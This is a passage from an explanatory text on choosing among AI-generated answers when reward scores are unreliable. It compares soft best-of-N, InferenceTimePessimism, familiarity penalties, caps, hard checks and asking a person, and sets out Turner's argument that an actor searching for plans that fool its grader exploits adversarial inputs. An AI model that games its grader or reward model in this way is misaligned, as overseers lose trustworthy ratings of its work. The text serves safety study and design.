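*Soft best-of-N* draws N answers and picks one by the same kind of soft selection as in the robot experiments. Khalaf and colleagues make an answer's chance of being picked proportional to exp(λ × score), so a larger λ favours high scores more strongly.

Options A, B and C from the first table have scores of 8, 7 and 5 and true values of 6, 7 and 3. At λ = 1, soft selection picks them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, for an average true value of 6.15. Argmax always picks A and gets 6. The gain comes from sometimes picking B, which has the highest true value but only the second-highest score.

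The formula offers little protection against one enormous faulty score. If one answer scores 50 and the rest score about 1, that answer is picked almost every time at λ = 1. Replacing each score with its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, prevents this, because the top answer is then at most exp(λ) times as likely to be picked as the bottom one.

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues introduced *Best-of-Poisson* to reduce them to one. The system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many answers. Averaging the best-of-N density over the possible values of N gives the density of the winner's quantile u:

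Σ e^(−μ) × μ^k/k! × (k + 1) × u^k = (μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Best-of-Poisson draws μ + 1 answers on average and raises no answer's probability by more than that factor. It closely imitates the optimal model for training with a KL penalty. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, when scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the optimal model to reach the same average score. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths without retraining the model. But if the very top scores are misleading, Best-of-Poisson with a large μ fails much as best-of-N does.

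### Choosing the setting with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' *HedgeTune* chooses N, λ or μ from data. It needs a set of answers that each have a score and a true value. It converts the scores to percentiles, then looks for the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the average true value. For soft best-of-N, this happens when score and true value are uncorrelated among the answers the system would choose.

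As an example, suppose answers at quantile u have an average true value of u − ½u^20. This rises to 0.84 near the 89th percentile, then drops to 0.5 at the very top. Best-of-N then has an average true value of:

N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 20))

| N | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The slope is 1/(N + 1)² − 10/(N + 20)², which is zero at about N = 7.8, so HedgeTune would set N to 8. Drawing at random from the top 20% of answers would do better still, averaging 0.78, because it is less likely to pick the misleading answers at the very top.

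The main difficulty is getting labelled data. If true values were easy to obtain for every answer, the system could use them to choose directly. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Any mistakes either model makes would then affect the setting.

The first test of the method used 60,000 answers to one prompt and an artificial score that was exact except at the top, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When this fault covered the top 5% of answers, soft selection with a tuned λ picked answers whose true value was on average about 10% higher than with best-of-N, once there were about 50 answers to choose from. In a second test, small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, whose scores were treated as the true values. For some of the small models, a quarter of the preference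 labels were flipped. Where true value peaked at some λ, tuning found that peak. Where favoring a small model's higher scores always lowered the true value, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores.

The slope can also be zero at a low point or a lesser peak, like the one at three attempts in the earlier example with two turning points. Calculating the average true value at each setting across the whole range would distinguish these points from the best setting, provided the labelled data include enough top-scoring answers.

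### InferenceTimePessimism

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, sets how far to trust high scores separately from the number of answers drawn. It aims for these probabilities:

new probability = base probability × max(0, (score − c)/β)

The designer sets β, and the system calculates the cutoff c that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below c are never chosen. For the three-answer model used earlier, the results are:

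| Answer | Score | Base model | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair | 5 | 30% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Excellent | 9 | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% |

With β = 2, c is 1, so the multipliers are 0, 2 and 4. The multiplier grows linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At β = 1, the excellent answer's multiplier is 3.7 times the fair answer's, compared with about 55 times under a KL penalty. An answer whose score is wrongly high therefore gets a much smaller boost.

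To draw from these probabilities, the system takes two steps:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and uses their scores to estimate c.
2. It draws up to N more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, so that an answer with the highest possible score is always accepted. It returns the first one accepted.

With β = 2 and a maximum score of 9, the second step accepts every excellent answer, half of the fair ones and none of the poor ones. If it accepts nothing in N attempts, it returns one more draw from the base model.

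More samples don't push the choice towards higher scores, because the target probabilities depend on β and not on N. A larger N only makes the estimate of c more accurate and a failure to accept anything less likely. Once N is large enough, Huang and colleagues prove that:

loss ≤ constant × [√(C × mean squared error) + β × C + mean squared error / β]

C is the coverage coefficient from the earlier bounds. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too much trust. They balance when β is √(mean squared error / C), and the overall loss is then within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss.

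With C = 10, a mean squared error of one in a million and the constant set to 1, the best β gives a bound of 0.0095, compared with 0.098 for best-of-N with 4,000 answers. Setting β ten times too high or too low raises the bound to about 0.035. However, the designer usually knows neither C nor the reward model's error, and the theorem requires tens of thousands of samples in this example. The theorem also only limits the loss, so accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the limit.

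In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per question, InferenceTimePessimism beat best-of-N in 8 of the 12 combinations of test and reward model. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, OASST, where it raised accuracy by 0.9% while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. Most of the other differences were within the margins of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because it was run with its best β while best-of-N was run with all 8,192 answers. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly matched or beat InferenceTimePessimism, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

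### Penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism applies the same caution to every high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unusual, because a reward model's scores are more likely to be wrong for answers unlike those it was trained on.

Their method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The training answers come from the base model, so the predictor does well on typical answers and badly on strange ones. The system then takes the argmax of:

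score − λ × prediction error

Training requires questions but not their correct answers. At selection time, the method adds about as much computation as scoring the answers once more.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it on new ones, then on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. OASST scored answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy with 512 answers per question, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

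| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, but this is better evidence of how poor its scores were there than of how well the penalty works.

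The penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, whether or not they are correct. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so some of the improvement may come from picking answers in the expected format. The penalty could also make a correct solution lose because its method is unusual, while an answer with a common mistake would keep its score.

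The predictor can also be too accurate. Larger predictors reproduced the training representations better but selected worse answers, apparently because they could also predict strange answers well. The designer needs some questions with known answers to choose λ, the weight given to the penalty. On GSM8K, a weight of 20% hardly helped, while 80% worked best.

### A cap on the number of answers

The simplest change to best-of-N is to stop at a smaller N. Gui, Shao and colleagues choose the limit separately for each combination of task and reward model, using answers already marked right or wrong:

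1. Split the questions into two halves.
2. On the first half, compare the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of the answers with the average accuracy.
3. If the top answers are worse than average, set the cap at the N that worked best on that half. Otherwise, leave N at its maximum of 32.
4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second half.

The last step matters because the N that does best on the first half does so partly by luck. Across all 65 pairings in the survey, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using 32 answers. In the six pairings where the top answers were worse than average, the gain was 9.2 points. Soft best-of-N applied to ranks gained almost as much overall, 0.68 points, and the same 9.2 points in those six pairings, so the results don't show that a cap is the better method.

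A cap on the number of answers is easy to explain and reduces computation, but it has to be chosen again when the task, the base model or the reward model changes. Where the reward model ranks answers worse than chance, the best cap is a single answer, so the reward model is not used to select.

### Hard checks before scoring

The rules so far always return an option, even if every option on the list is bad. A *hard check* removes every option that fails a test before any scores are compared. For example, a delivery robot might discard all routes that cross a closed area, then take the fastest of the rest.

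A hard check excludes any plan that breaks a rule, whatever its score. Subtracting a penalty from the score may not, because a rule-breaking plan that scores 50 still beats a lawful plan that scores 25 if the penalty is 20. A sound check guarantees that every option it passes has the required property, however unreliable the scores are, but it may discard every option on the list.

If a check sometimes passes harmful options, picking the highest-scoring option can magnify its errors. Suppose 1% of options are harmful and the check misses one in 100 of those. About one in 10,000 of the options that pass is then harmful. If the system takes the best of 100 options that pass, and harmful ones tend to score highly, the chance of a harmful choice can be as high as 1%, the same as the share of harmful options before the check. In the robot experiments described earlier, a filter that used the same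 faulty simulator as the score let through more unsafe movements as the list grew. A check is more useful when its mistakes have different causes from the score's.

### A minimum lead and the option to ask

A system can also act only when the top option is clearly ahead, and otherwise ask a person. If each score is off by at most e, a lead of more than 2e guarantees that the top option is the best one listed, as shown earlier. But the system will often ask when the choice hardly matters, because two excellent options with similar scores produce no clear lead. Two wordings of the same answer cause the same problem unless the system groups them first. Neither a clear lead nor a minimum score rules out a better option that is missing from the list.

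If the designer knows how bad a mistake would be, they can calculate when the system should answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −9 and no answer 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only if p exceeds 90%. If a person can supply the right answer, but asking them reduces its value by 0.2, then asking is worth 0.8, and the system should answer by itself only if p exceeds 98%.

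If a system puts "ask a person" on a long list with its own score and takes the highest-scoring option, it will almost never ask. Suppose asking is worth 1 and has an exact score, while 1,000 other options are worth 0 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 1,000 scores averages 3.24, so the system picks an option worth 0 practically every time. The designer has to shrink the other scores first, or estimate p from the system's record of selected answers.

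### Turner's case against searching for high ratings

Alex Turner argues that designers should avoid setting the search against the score in the first place. In a series of posts from late 2022 that includes *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he considers AI designs in which an actor searches for plans and a grader rates them. A plan that fools the grader is an *adversarial input*, meaning an input that makes a system produce a badly wrong output. If the actor's goal is a high rating, such a plan achieves that goal completely. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that no possible plan would fool, and a more capable actor will be better at finding plans that fool it.

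He prefers agents that care about the outcome itself. He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares only about whether his mother would judge that he is working hard, so any trick that convinces her helps him. The second cares about working hard, so fooling his mother doesn't help him.

One objection is that the second child also has to evaluate plans, so he could choose one that fools his own judgement. Turner answers that using judgement to compare plans is different from searching for whatever would get the highest rating. A child who wants to work hard has a reason to avoid situations where his judgement is unreliable, because a mistake would defeat his purpose, while a child who wants the rating has a reason to seek them out.

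Another objection is that designers could use a stronger grader, perhaps one as intelligent as the actor or one that distrusts unfamiliar plans. Turner replies that the two parts would still be working against each other, so the design would be safe only as long as the actor couldn't fool the grader. He objects to an agent whose goal is a high rating, but not to using ratings during training. As in his essay on reward, he argues that training on ratings need not produce such an agent.

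His distinction identifies a real difference in what an agent has reason to do, but it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. An agent that sincerely wants to work hard, compares 1,000 plans and takes the one it expects to work best will still tend to overestimate how well that plan will work. It would have good reason to discount its estimate or test the plan first. The larger, practical difficulty is that a designer can program a quantilizer but can't yet reliably train a chosen goal into a model or verify which goal it has.

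### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the designer must know in advance | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | A good threshold, corrected for errors in the scores | Accepts poor options or never stops |
| Quantilizer | How much harm the base distribution does | The limit on harm is too low by the same factor |
| Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson | The right λ or μ, from answers with known true values | Behaves like a random pick or like best-of-N |
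| InferenceTimePessimism | The reward model's error and the base model's coverage, or labelled answers for choosing β | Too cautious or too trusting, by a limited amount |
| Familiarity penalty | Typical questions, and some known answers for choosing λ | Rejects unusual good answers or keeps familiar mistakes |
| Budget cap | Labelled answers for the same task and models | Stops too early or too late |
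| Hard check | A sound test for the property that matters | Selection favours whatever slips through |
| Minimum lead | The largest error in any score | Acts on false leads or asks too often |
| Option to ask | The chance that a selected answer is right, and the cost of mistakes | Answers when it should ask, or the reverse |
| Turner's proposal | How to train an agent to have a particular goal | The agent pursues something else |

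Some of this knowledge is much easier to get than the rest. In mathematics and programming, a computer can mark thousands of answers, so a developer can easily tune λ or a budget cap. But measuring a one-in-a-million rate of harm takes millions of trials, and there may be no trials of a new kind of action.

A system could also combine these rules by discarding plans that fail a hard check, drawing at random from the top 1% of the rest, and asking a person if no plan passes. The quantilizer's limit then applies to the harm that remains after the check, so the designer needs to measure the base distribution with the check in place.
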